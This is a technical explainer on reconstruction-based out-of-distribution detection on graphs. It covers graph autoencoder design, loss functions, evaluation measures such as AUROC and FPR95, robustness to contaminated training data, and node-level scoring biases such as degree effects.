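# Reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detection on graphs

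## What a reconstruction score is and what it is meant to detect

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the population that supplied a model's training data. Inputs from that population are called in-distribution (ID). A program that predicts whether a molecule is toxic will produce a confident prediction even for a kind of molecule absent from its training data, and the prediction may be worthless. A separate detector can send the molecule to a chemist instead.

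Reconstruction-based detectors use a model that learns to compress familiar inputs and rebuild them from the compressed form. The model's error on a new input serves as an indirect measure of how unfamiliar that input is. Engineers have long used this method on tables, images and video. Graphs complicate it because the model must rebuild both the items and the links between them.

### From a graph to a score

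A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j when an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Its feature matrix X has one row per node, describing what that node is like. Take ethanol with the hydrogen left out: two carbons and an oxygen in a chain, C–C–O. If the columns of X stand for carbon and oxygen, then

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

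Dimethyl ether has the same three non-hydrogen atoms as ethanol, but in the order C–O–C instead of C–C–O. Its adjacency matrix A is identical and its feature matrix X has the same rows in a different order, yet at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. The two graphs differ only in which atom is at which position in the chain, so a detector that only counted atoms, or only looked at the shape of the chain, would miss the difference.

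A graph neural network (GNN) picks up such differences by message passing: it repeatedly combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection*, give the usual form of one round as

$$h_i^{(l)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)}+\mathrm{AGG}\{h_j^{(l-1)}: j\in N_i\}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is node i's row of X, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, AGG is a sum or a mean, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In ethanol, both carbons start as (1, 0). If we leave out W and σ and use a sum, after one round the end carbon has (2, 0) and the middle carbon, which is next to the oxygen, has (2, 1). A second round adds information from nodes two steps away. However, many rounds make the vectors of connected nodes more and more alike, so an unusual node can become hard to distinguish from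 the nodes around it.

A graph autoencoder uses a GNN as its encoder, turning A and X into a matrix Z with one short vector $z_i$ per node. A decoder then works back from Z:

$$\hat A_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i z_j^{\top}),\qquad \hat X=\mathrm{GNN}_{dec}(Z,A).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the first formula gives the probability that an edge exists. An inner product of 2 between two node vectors gives 0.88, and an inner product of −2 gives 0.12. A second GNN, which passes messages along the original edges, reconstructs the features. Some autoencoders reconstruct only A or only X.

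Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt matrices resemble the originals. Afterwards the remaining error on a node becomes its score, which Qiao and colleagues write as

$$S(v_i)=(1-\alpha)\,\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2+\alpha\,\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2 .$$

The vectors $a_i$ and $x_i$ are the node's rows of A and X. The first term is the structure error, the second is the feature error, and α sets the balance between them.

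Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained only on hydrocarbons has to reconstruct ethanol. It reconstructs every atom as mostly carbon, with features (0.9, 0.1). Both end atoms have the row (0, 1, 0) in A, which the model reconstructs as (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), so the structure error is 0.24 for each. The feature error is 0.14 for the end carbon and 1.27 for the oxygen. With α = 0.5, the end carbon scores 0.19 and the oxygen scores 0.76.

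Reconstruction-based detection assumes that a model trained on ID data reconstructs OOD data badly, and Qiao and colleagues correctly list this as an assumption. The argument for it is that a narrow code has room only for the regularities of the training data, so anything that departs from them is lost in reconstruction. But the training objective only reduces errors on the training data and has no term that raises them elsewhere. Whether errors are larger on unfamiliar graphs depends on the model and the graphs.

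Under the general rule in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a detector flags an item as OOD if its score S exceeds a threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. In the example, any τ between 0.19 and 0.76 would flag the oxygen and accept the end carbon. The direction of the inequality is worth checking when reading papers, because *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes large scores as evidence of OOD data but prints a rule that flags small ones.

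### Nodes, whole graphs and the choice of target

A detector can score single nodes or entire graphs. Node-level detection typically looks for unfamiliar nodes within one large graph, such as unfamiliar transactions in a payment network that links transactions to accounts and devices. ID and OOD nodes are in the same graph and may share edges, so message passing mixes their representations before scoring. Graph-level detection gives one score to each of many separate graphs, such as candidate drug molecules. An unfamiliar molecule may consist entirely of familiar atoms, and its novelty may lie in one small part that an average over all nodes would dilute.

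The two settings also differ in what the model sees during training. Graph-level detectors usually train on a separate collection of ID graphs. At node level, the unlabelled test nodes are often present in the training graph, so an autoencoder that reconstructs the entire graph is trained on the same nodes it should later flag as OOD. The premise then depends on OOD nodes being rare, because the code mostly fits the normal nodes when they are the majority.

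"Outside the population" also needs to be defined by how the data differ. The target may be an unseen class, as when a citation network contains papers on a topic missing from the labelled examples. It may be a shift in features with the edges unchanged, or a shift in structure with the features unchanged. It may also be a new source, such as another dataset, region or period, where features, structure and the mix of classes can all change together. Wang and colleagues build several tests of this last kind by training on one dataset and drawing the OOD graphs from a related one, for example training on ENZYMES and using PROTEINS as OOD.

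Their benchmark, UB-GOLD, also labels some graphs differently in different tests. It uses AIDS, a collection of 2,000 molecules screened for activity against HIV, in two tests. In the class-based test, the larger class is ID, and 80 molecules from the smaller class are OOD. In the cross-dataset test, all of AIDS is ID, and the OOD molecules come from another collection, DHFR. A molecule from the smaller class therefore counts as OOD in the first test and ID in the second, although its A and X are the same.

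An autoencoder can cope with that, because the two tests use different training graphs and so produce different models. Cai and colleagues describe a harder case, a graph of a known class that comes from a new domain. The graph is ID if the aim is to find new classes, but OOD if the aim is to find data from new domains. The training graphs may be the same under both aims, in which case an autoencoder trained without labels gives the graph the same error under both, and any threshold must be wrong for one of them. Improving the model doesn't fix this, because its training doesn't include information about which changes are acceptable.

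### The debt to anomaly detection

Most reconstruction scores for graphs come from anomaly detection, the search for items that depart from what is normal in some application. Typical targets include nodes with extreme features, nodes with unusually dense links between separate communities, and nodes whose features clash with those of their own community. Wang and colleagues argue that, without labels, graph-level anomaly detection and OOD detection share one goal, and UB-GOLD tests 18 methods from both fields on the same 35 datasets. Cai and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the tasks coincide when the normal population defines ID and the anomalies define OOD. For example, a chemist would not consider an ordinary molecule from a new laboratory anomalous, but a test of data source would label it OOD.

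The assumption about rarity does not always carry over either. In the UB-GOLD dataset Tox21_p53, anomalies make up 0.34% of the graphs, but the test that pairs two collections of film-industry networks, IMDB-MULTI and IMDB-BINARY, has 150 OOD graphs and 150 ID graphs. Such an OOD population can be quite regular, perhaps more regular than the training data, and regular graphs tend to be easy to compress. A method that detects scattered anomalies well therefore needs separate testing before anyone relies on it to detect a whole unfamiliar population.

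### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures dominate the reported results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item scores higher than a randomly chosen ID item, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(S^{+}>S^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(S^{+}=S^{-}),$$

where $S^{+}$ is the OOD item's score and $S^{-}$ the ID item's. If three ID graphs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD graphs score 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD graph wins five of the six possible pairings, and the AUROC is 83%. Chance is 50%. A value well below 50% means that the score does carry information but ranks the items backwards, with the OOD graphs rebuilt better than the ID ones.

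AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes to expect at a particular one. FPR95 is meant to do that, but papers define it in two opposite ways. Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ID items pass, and report the share of OOD items that also pass. Other papers set it so that the detector catches 95% of OOD items, and report the share of ID items that it wrongly flags. The two versions are easy to confuse because lower is better in both.

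The two conventions for FPR95 can give very different results. If 90 of 100 OOD graphs score above all 100 ID graphs and the other 10 score below them all, the AUROC is 90%. Under the convention of Cai and colleagues, FPR95 is 10%, because only the 10 low-scoring OOD graphs are mistaken for ID. Under the opposite convention, the detector must catch at least five of those 10, so the threshold must fall below all the ID graphs, and FPR95 is 100%. This case is plausible for reconstruction scores because it only requires a minority of OOD graphs to be easy to reconstruct.

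### Reconstruction as training signal and as score

It is not obvious which detectors count as reconstruction-based. The first version of the survey by Cai and colleagues, from 2025, made reconstruction one of four families of graph OOD detection and gave OpenWGL, OSSC and PGR-MOOD as examples. The current version sorts 63 methods into six families by the mechanism that separates ID from OOD, such as a classifier's confidence or the density of the training data, and no longer includes a reconstruction family. Cai and colleagues do not say why they dropped it, but the decision is easy to understand from how the three methods reject an input.

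*OpenWGL* (Wu, Pan and Zhu, 2020) detects nodes of unseen classes. Its model contains a graph autoencoder, but it doesn't use the decoder at test time. The variational encoder produces a probability distribution for each node's vector, and the decoder rebuilds the adjacency matrix A. The reconstruction loss is one part of the training objective, which also rewards correct labels and discourages overconfidence on unlabelled nodes. To test a node, the program draws 100 vectors from its distribution, passes each through a classifier and averages the class probabilities. It rejects the node if the highest average is at or below a threshold.

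Wu and colleagues also trained a version without the reconstruction loss and its companion term, which keeps the node distributions close to a standard Gaussian. On the citation network Cora, with one class unseen, accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 82.4%. With three classes unseen, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.5%, although macro F1, which weights all classes equally, dropped from 75.2% to 70.5%. Wu and colleagues call the full model significantly better, which seems generous, since the accuracies differ by at most about one percentage point across their three datasets. Removing the penalty on overconfidence lowered accuracy by about five points on Cora with one unseen class, so most of the detection here comes from the classifier.

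OSSC applies the same design to graphs that change over time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamic Variational Framework for Open-World Node Classification in Structured Sequences*, train a recurrent variational autoencoder partly by rebuilding A at each time step. For rejection they use OpenMax, which recalibrates a classifier's class scores to leave some probability for an unknown class. The autoencoder loss helps more than it does in OpenWGL. Without it, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.2% on a network of brain regions with two unknown classes, and from 61.1% to 59.2% on the co-author network DBLP-5 with one unknown class. These results are evidence that learning to rebuild edges yields useful node vectors, but they don't show whether badly rebuilt nodes are OOD, because OSSC doesn't score nodes by their reconstruction error.

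PGR-MOOD compares each input with prototype graphs from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step. Its score therefore measures the input's distance to these prototypes rather than to its own reconstruction.

The two uses differ in whether the detector needs the decoder after training. Deleting it then would not change which nodes OpenWGL and OSSC reject, but it would disable a detector that uses reconstruction error as its score. Detectors that score this way are still common, mostly under the heading of anomaly detection. Qiao and colleagues treat reconstruction as one of five main training tasks in that field, and UB-GOLD has a category for it.

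## Choosing and training a graph autoencoder

When a detector scores graphs by reconstruction error, the choice of encoder, decoder and loss affects the errors and therefore which graphs it flags. Most of the standard choices come from *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced the graph autoencoder (GAE) and its variational version (VGAE). Kipf and Welling designed both models to predict missing citations between papers, not to detect unfamiliar papers. Much of the later evidence about design choices comes from classification, and some of it doesn't apply to detection.

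### The encoder

Kipf and Welling's encoder is a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN):

$$Z=\tilde A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde A X W_0)\,W_1,\qquad \tilde A=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In this formula A also links each node to itself, and the diagonal matrix D holds each node's number of links, $d_i$. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors, where the link between i and j has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$.

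This weighted sum is close to an average, so it can hide how many neighbors an atom has. If carbon is coded as 1, each atom in a ring of six carbons has three links, including one to itself, and gets 3 × 1/3 = 1. Each atom in a cluster of four carbons, all bonded to one another, has four links and gets 4 × 1/4 = 1. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum instead and passes it through a small neural network. The plain sum is 3 for each ring atom and 4 for each cluster atom, so the two shapes stay distinct.

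That is a good reason to prefer GIN for scoring whole graphs, but there is little direct evidence on how much it helps. *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a GIN encoder in every method it compared, so its results can't isolate the encoder's effect. *GraphMAE* (Hou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared network types, but in the decoder and for classification. GIN was slightly better than GCN on the MUTAG molecules (88.2% against 87.8%). On the Cora citation network, a graph attention network, which learns a weight for each neighbour, reached 84.2% against 81.3% for GCN.

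Each encoder layer carries information one edge further, as *Decoupling feature propagation from the design of graph auto-encoders* (2019) points out for GCNs. In a ring of ten atoms, an atom receives information from the atom opposite it only at the fifth layer. A decoder that passes messages extends this reach by its own number of layers. According to *Rethinking Graph Masked Autoencoders through Alignment and Uniformity* (2024), GraphMAE reconstructs a node from everything within k edges of it, where k is the total number of encoder and decoder layers.

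Adding layers increases the smoothing described earlier. Kipf and Welling used two layers, and Kim and colleagues chose between three and five for whole graphs. Two or three layers seem safer for single nodes, because the score depends on a node remaining distinct from its surroundings.

### The decoders, and which matrix to rebuild

GAE's structure decoder, the inner product with a sigmoid given earlier, has no weights of its own, so the encoder must give linked nodes vectors that point in similar directions. This conflicts with storing features in the same vectors. For example, the vectors of a carbon and an oxygen bonded to it must be similar to rebuild the bond but different to rebuild the elements. Kim and colleagues put a two-layer network h before the inner product, so that $\hat A=\mathrm{sigmoid}(h(Z)h(Z)^{\top})$, and found in preliminary tests that a network of this kind improved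 plain GAE too. The decoder still uses an inner product, so it is still limited in which graphs it can represent.

A vector's inner product with itself is never negative, so $\hat A_{ii}$ is always at least 0.5. This is compatible with Kipf and Welling's choice to set the diagonal of A to 1. If the diagonal is 0, as in the ethanol matrix, each of its entries adds a cross-entropy error of at least 0.69 that training cannot remove. Averaged over all n² entries, this adds at least 0.23 for a three-atom molecule and 0.002 for a protein with 284 nodes, so small graphs get a higher error just because of their size. The simplest remedy is to leave the diagonal out of both the loss and the score.

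The feature decoder can be a second GNN or, as in Kim and colleagues' detector, a small network applied separately to each node's encoded vector. The small network can use only that node's vector, so the vector must hold the node's features, whereas a GNN can also draw on the neighbours' vectors. Hou and colleagues found that a GNN decoder worked better for classification, scoring 84.2% on Cora against 82.2% for a decoder applied to each node separately.

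They also rebuilt only X, because predicting structure did not improve their classification accuracy. That choice looks wrong for detection, at least for whole graphs. On DD, a collection of protein graphs, Kim and colleagues' full detector reached an AUROC of 80.5%. It reached 79.4% with structure errors alone, averaged over both choices of the normal class, and only 61.8% with feature errors alone.

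Kim and colleagues also used the training losses of GAE and GraphMAE as anomaly scores. GAE, which reconstructs the adjacency matrix A, had the higher average AUROC on six of ten datasets, including DD, where it scored 64.7% against about 57% for GraphMAE. But in Hou and colleagues' classification test on Cora, GraphMAE scored 84.2% and GAE 71.5%. An encoder can apparently produce node vectors that work well for classification even when its reconstruction errors are a poor measure of novelty.

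### Losses for edges

The usual structure loss is binary cross-entropy, here with a weight ω on the edges:

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\omega A_{ij}\log\hat A_{ij}+(1-A_{ij})\log(1-\hat A_{ij})\Big].$$

The alternative is squared error, $\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\hat A_{ij})^2$. It differs most from cross-entropy on confident mistakes. If the decoder gives a real edge a probability of 0.01, the unweighted cross-entropy for that edge is 4.6, while the squared error is 0.98 and cannot exceed 1. A few badly missed edges can therefore dominate a cross-entropy score, which helps if the novelty lies in those edges but hurts if they are noise.

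The weight is there because most entries of A are zeros. The graphs in DD average 284 nodes and 716 edges, so a decoder that predicts no edges at all is right on about 98% of the entries. Kim and colleagues set

$$\omega=\Big(\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}}-1\Big)^{\tau}.$$

The expression in brackets is the number of non-edges divided by the number of edges, about 55 for an average DD graph. With τ = 0 there is no weighting, and with τ = 1 edges and non-edges have the same total weight. With τ = 2 each edge in the average DD graph counts about 3,000 times as much as a non-edge. Kim and colleagues tried all three values and kept the best for each dataset. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) print the ratio upside down in *DeNoise*. For any positive τ, that would make edges in a sparse graph count for less than non-edges, so it is worth checking the code before copying the formula.

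Weighting can also make the decoder's outputs far too high to read as edge probabilities. If τ = 1 and the model has learned nothing that separates edges from non-edges, the loss is smallest when every pair gets an output of 0.5, even though only 2% of pairs are edges. Kim and colleagues use ω in training but not when computing the score, so pairs wrongly rebuilt as edges can make up much of a sparse graph's score.

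### Losses for features

Squared error is the obvious choice for X, but Hou and colleagues argue against it. It grows with the length of the feature vectors, a few extreme values can dominate it, and in their preliminary runs it fell almost to zero without the model having learned much. They use a scaled cosine error instead, which for one node is

$$\Big(1-\frac{x_i^{\top}\hat x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat x_i\rVert}\Big)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1.$$

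With γ = 1, this is the plain cosine error. In the earlier ethanol example, a hydrocarbon model rebuilds each atom as (0.9, 0.1). The squared error is 0.02 for a carbon and 1.62 for the oxygen, and the cosine errors are 0.006 and 0.89. With γ = 2, the cosine errors become 0.00004 and 0.79, so the easily rebuilt carbons have almost no effect on training.

In Hou and colleagues' tests, replacing scaled cosine error with squared error lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 79.1% on Cora, but only from 88.2% to 86.3% on MUTAG, where each feature vector marks an atom type. For such categories, cross-entropy may be enough. *Self-Supervised Learning on Molecular Graphs* (2025) reports 71.7% with cross-entropy and 71.0% with scaled cosine error when predicting molecular properties. Detection results also favour cosine error. Kim and colleagues' full detector, which uses the unscaled version, did better on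 eight of ten datasets than variants with squared feature error or without edge dropping.

Cosine error ignores the length of the feature vector, and this matters more for detection than for classification. If every feature of a transaction is ten times its usual size, the vector still points in the usual direction, and a decoder that reproduces that direction gets an error of zero. Where size can be a sign of novelty, squared error on standardised features is the better choice, or the detector can use both errors.

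### The variational version

In a VGAE the encoder gives each node a mean vector $\mu_i$ and a vector of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ instead of a single code. The program then draws $z_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\odot\varepsilon$, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and decodes as before. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(Z\mid X,A)}\big[-\log p(A\mid Z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(Z\mid X,A)\,\Vert\,p(Z)\big],$$

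where q is the encoder's distribution and p(Z) is a standard Gaussian, the prior. The first term is the reconstruction error averaged over the noise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one node it is $\tfrac12\sum_k(\mu_{ik}^2+\sigma_{ik}^2-1-\ln\sigma_{ik}^2)$, which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1.

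The noise limits how much detail the code can carry. However, the prior suits the inner-product decoder badly. The KL term pulls vectors towards zero, where their inner products are also near zero and the sigmoid gives every pair an edge probability of about 0.5. The decoder needs vectors well away from zero to rule edges in or out. Kipf and Welling raise this doubt themselves, and their link-prediction results are mixed. On Cora, VGAE scored 91.4% and GAE 91.0%, but on PubMed, another citation network, VGAE scored 94.4% and GAE 96.4%.

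Sampling the codes makes the score random. Suppose two linked nodes each have a one-dimensional code with mean 1.41 and standard deviation 0.5. If both codes equal their means, their inner product is 2 and the edge probability is 0.88. Across draws, the inner product typically lies between 1 and 3, and the probability between 0.73 and 0.95, so a score from a single draw is unreliable when it falls near the detection threshold.

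Decoding the means removes the randomness from the score. Averaging the error over many draws only reduces the randomness, but it also raises the scores of nodes with uncertain codes. This happens because cross-entropy is a convex function of the inner product, so for any pair of different nodes the average error is never less than the error at the means, and the gap widens as the standard deviations grow. A detector can also add the KL term to the score, and then flag a graph with unusual codes even if the decoder rebuilds it well. Neither averaging nor the KL term is sure to help, because the encoder learns its means and standard deviations from ID data only, and nothing in training makes them unusual for OOD graphs.

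### Capacity and copying

A graph autoencoder that is too small reconstructs every graph poorly, but its error can still vary with edge density. In the extreme case, the decoder gives every pair of nodes an edge probability of 0.1, matching training graphs in which 10% of pairs are edges. Its mean cross-entropy is 0.33 on such a graph, 0.54 on one with 20% edges and 0.22 on one with 5%. The score then depends only on density, and the sparser graph scores as more familiar than the training data. On a benchmark whose OOD graphs happen to be denser than the training graphs, the detector would still appear to work.

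A model that is too large has the opposite fault. It copies its input, so the error is small for every graph. Hou and colleagues note that autoencoders risk learning to do this when the code is longer than the input. The risk is small for images because they have many pixels, but many graphs have few features per node. Nodes in the PROTEINS dataset have three features, while Kipf and Welling's code has 16 entries per node.

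Shortening the code doesn't reliably stop an autoencoder from reconstructing abnormal graphs well. In principle, a code of two numbers can distinguish all of the roughly 40 atom types in the AIDS dataset by giving each type its own point on a circle. A suitable decoder can then recover every type exactly, so it would reconstruct an oxygen atom in an impossible position as accurately as one in a normal position.

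Masking hides the features that the model must reconstruct. GraphMAE replaces the features of a random subset of nodes, often half of them, with a learned placeholder vector, and computes the loss only on those nodes. Before decoding, it overwrites their codes with another placeholder, so the decoder has to rely on their neighbours. Without input masking, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.7% on Cora and from 88.2% to 82.6% on MUTAG. Overwriting the codes matters less. It raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Cora, and *Self-Supervised Learning on Molecular Graphs* found no clear benefit, with 71.0% without it and 70.6% with it.

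The equivalent technique for the adjacency matrix A is edge dropping. Kim and colleagues delete a random fraction of the edges from the encoder's input but train the decoder to rebuild the full matrix, so the model can't copy the deleted edges from its input. They give the encoder the complete graph when scoring.

The best amount of masking depends on the graph. A few visible nodes are enough to fill in the rest when neighbours resemble each other, but not in heterophilic graphs, where edges tend to join unlike nodes. *Discrepancy-Aware Graph Mask Auto-Encoder* (2025) reports that GraphMAE's accuracy on one heterophilic graph, Roman, fell from 46.7% to 38.2% as the share of masked nodes rose to 80%. The accuracy of a variant that learns to rebuild the differences between neighbours fell only from 75.5% to 73.5%.

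These are classification results, and the effect was much smaller in the one direct test on detection. *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) varied the mask ratio in GraphIDS, a detector that reconstructs vectors describing network traffic. On one of four datasets, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.866 without masking, 0.877 with 15% masked and 0.822 with 70% masked. On the others it changed by little more than 0.01, and ratios of 70% or more made training unstable. GraphIDS masks attention between traffic flows rather than node features, so this isn't quite a test of GraphMAE's method. Still, the results support light masking over the heavy masking that works for classification.

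For classification, Hou and colleagues feed the encoder the unmasked graph at test time, which is fine because they discard the decoder. A detector needs the decoder, and GraphMAE's training loss covers only masked nodes. Masking nodes during scoring too, for instance in two passes that each hide a different half, keeps scoring consistent with training.

When a node is masked, the score measures how well its surroundings predict it, which is not quite the same as how familiar it is. Suppose the training molecules include both C–C–C and C–C–O. If the end atom is masked, the rest of the chain can't determine whether it was carbon or oxygen, so the model makes large errors on familiar molecules.

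Choosing the capacity is harder than in most machine learning, because a lower validation loss may only mean that the model copies its input better. Kim and colleagues chose vector size, depth and τ with a validation set that contained 5% of the known anomalies. In the UB-GOLD benchmark, Wang and colleagues searched for the settings that did best on the test set, to estimate each method's upper limit. Neither approach is possible when the OOD graphs are truly unknown. A rough substitute is to shuffle the features or rewire the edges of held-out ID graphs. If the damaged graphs get the same reconstruction errors as the originals, the model is either copying or has learned nothing.

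### Training data that already contain outliers

Real training data is rarely guaranteed to contain only in-distribution examples. *AutoGraphAD* (2025), for example, describes a variational graph autoencoder for network traffic and deliberately leaves different proportions of attacks in its training data. In node-level detection, as noted earlier, contamination is normal. The risk is that a model trained on outliers will learn to reconstruct them.

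Chen and colleagues measured how much contaminated training data harms graph-level detection. They added anomalous graphs to clean training sets, up to 30% of the number of normal graphs, or 23% of the enlarged set. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs for four of their ten methods, with clean training data and with the most contaminated. MUSE, which is Kim and colleagues' detector, and HimNet rely on reconstruction, while SIGNET compares different views of a graph and OCGTL learns a compact region for normal graphs.

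| Dataset | MUSE | HimNet | SIGNET | OCGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.7 → 99.3 | 99.7 → 98.3 | 96.5 → 64.1 | 99.9 → 89.0 |
| COX2 | 67.5 → 67.9 | 69.5 → 67.8 | 71.0 → 65.0 | 57.2 → 54.8 |
| DD | 80.4 → 79.8 | 80.6 → 79.5 | 71.1 → 59.6 | 79.5 → 78.8 |
| DHFR | 66.0 → 65.9 | 63.4 → 62.4 | 63.7 → 60.2 | 57.4 → 49.9 |
| ENZYMES | 66.6 → 69.8 | 57.6 → 57.8 | 61.9 → 55.4 | 66.4 → 61.1 |
| PROTEINS_full | 77.1 → 77.1 | 73.4 → 73.4 | 72.2 → 66.1 | 67.7 → 59.1 |

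Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that all the existing methods drop precipitously once anomalies enter the training set. Neither reconstruction method loses as much as two points on any of these datasets, although SIGNET does collapse on AIDS, mostly with the first 10% of contamination. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test and found that MUSE lost less than the two other strong detectors they tried. Wang and colleagues conclude that most methods in UB-GOLD are vulnerable to OOD graphs in the training data, which allows for exceptions.

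The flat results are weaker evidence on the harder datasets. An AUROC of 66% on DHFR can't fall far before it reaches chance (50%), and the standard deviations on DHFR and COX2 range from about 6 to 12 points, enough to hide a moderate decline. The AIDS result is stronger evidence, because MUSE stayed above 99% after training on hundreds of molecules of the kind it had to flag. Perhaps the two classes differ in a property such as density, which affects the mean error however well the model fits.

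Model capacity probably matters too. The loss is an average, so a small model uses its limited code to reconstruct the majority, while a large one can learn to reconstruct the outliers as well. Chen and colleagues didn't vary model size together with contamination, so this remains a guess. It is also unclear how far these results apply to single nodes, because outlier nodes pass messages to their neighbors.

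Chen and colleagues designed DeNoise to separate normal graphs from anomalous ones in the training data while it trains on both. It first trains an ordinary autoencoder on all the graphs and averages each graph's node vectors into one vector. It provisionally treats graphs as normal if their vectors resemble most of the others. It then blends typical node vectors from these graphs into the codes of all graphs, and uses a second loss to pull codes towards the presumed normal graphs and away from the presumed anomalies.

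With 30% contamination, it reached 68.4% on DHFR and 73.9% on ENZYMES, compared with 65.9% and 69.8% for MUSE. Those gains are smaller than the spread between runs. The sorting step also relies on outliers being rare and unlike the majority, so it could discard a small group of ID graphs.

### The cost of rebuilding every pair

A structure decoder produces n² numbers. For an average DD protein that is about 81,000, which a modern processor handles easily. A payment network with a million nodes has 10¹² pairs, which would take four terabytes to store at four bytes each. Rebuilding only X avoids this because the output grows in proportion to n, but it loses the structure errors, which provided most of the signal on DD.

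The other option is to reconstruct only a sample of the node pairs. Kim and colleagues tested a version of MUSE in which the number of sampled entries grows in proportion to n. AUROC fell from 68.1% to 66.0% on MalNetTiny, a dataset of large graphs, and from 72.8% to 72.2% on the molecules of OVCAR-8. Both drops are within the standard deviations. Sampling saved no time. MalNetTiny took 0.05 seconds per graph instead of 0.03, and OVCAR-8 took 0.004 either way. This may be because graphics processors multiply whole matrices very efficiently, so computing only some entries is no faster at this size. On much larger graphs, the full matrix won't fit in memory, and sampling becomes necessary even if it is slower.

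An average over sampled pairs is a fair estimate of the average over all pairs, so sampling still detects novelty that is spread through the whole graph, but it may miss local novelty. Suppose a graph with 1,000 nodes is unusual in only 20 pairs, which fill 40 of the million entries in A. A sample of ten entries per node covers 1% of the matrix and misses all 40 about two times in three. Qiao and colleagues likewise note that methods that cut large graphs into sampled subgraphs often fail to capture the full structure.

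Keeping every real edge and sampling only the non-edges helps, and Kipf and Welling suggested this as an alternative to weighting. It takes little computation in a sparse graph, and it guarantees that the score includes every edge the decoder failed to rebuild. The score can still miss a link that the decoder predicts but the graph lacks.

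## Scoring single nodes

A node's reconstruction error depends on how many links it has and on its neighbours' features, sometimes more than on anything unusual about the node itself. This makes much of the published evidence hard to interpret, because researchers often created their test outliers by adding links.

### How DOMINANT scores a node

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced DOMINANT, a common baseline in later papers. According to *BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022), a two-layer GCN produces one code for each node, and both decoders use that code. The feature decoder is another two-layer GCN. The structure decoder applies one more GCN layer and then takes the inner product of every pair of nodes. On Cora, each paper's code of perhaps 64 numbers is used to rebuild its 1,433 word features and 2,708 possible links, one for each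 paper in the dataset.

A node's score is the weighted sum from the ethanol example, with weight α on the feature error and 1 − α on the structure error. Training minimizes the same combination, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) explains, so α affects the codes as well as the final ranking. By default, the version of *DOMINANT* in PyGOD, Liu and colleagues' software library, sets α to 0.5 and omits the sigmoid. Without the sigmoid, a reconstructed adjacency entry can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. An inner product of 5 for an unlinked pair adds 25 to the squared error, as much as 25 links reconstructed as 0.

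### The effect of degree

A node's degree is its number of links, and the structure error depends heavily on it. Liu and Dou, in *Source code for pygod.nn.functional*, sum the squared errors along a node's row and take the square root. Consider a graph of 1,000 nodes and a decoder that predicts 0.01 for every pair, so it has learned nothing about any particular node. A node with 5 links has five errors of 0.99 and 995 errors of 0.01, which gives a structure error of 2.24. A node with 100 links gets 9.9. For any constant prediction p and a node of degree $d_i$,

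$$\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2^2=d_i(1-p)^2+(n-d_i)p^2=d_i(1-2p)+np^2 .$$

When p is small, a node's structure error is roughly the square root of its degree, so ranking nodes by this error is the same as ranking them by their number of links.

Training weakens this effect to the extent that the decoder learns to rebuild the links. If it gives each of the 100 links a value of 0.9 and everything else 0.01, the error drops from 9.9 to 1.04. Hubs whose links are hard to predict keep their high scores, even if they are ordinary nodes.

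Averaging over the row instead of summing doesn't help, because every row has the same length. Dividing each error by the square root of the node's degree gives 1.00 and 0.99 here. However, this can hide anomalies when a high degree is a real warning sign, as it sometimes is in a ring of fraudulent accounts that trade mostly with one another. Counting links would reveal those accounts without an autoencoder.

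### Weighting structure against features

The weight α combines two errors that are on different scales. Suppose account A has 5 links and poorly reconstructed features, with a structure error of 2.24 and a feature error of 1.2. Account B has 100 links and well-reconstructed features, with errors of 9.9 and 0.1. At α = 0.5, A scores 1.72 and B scores 5.00. A ranks above B only when α is greater than about 0.87.

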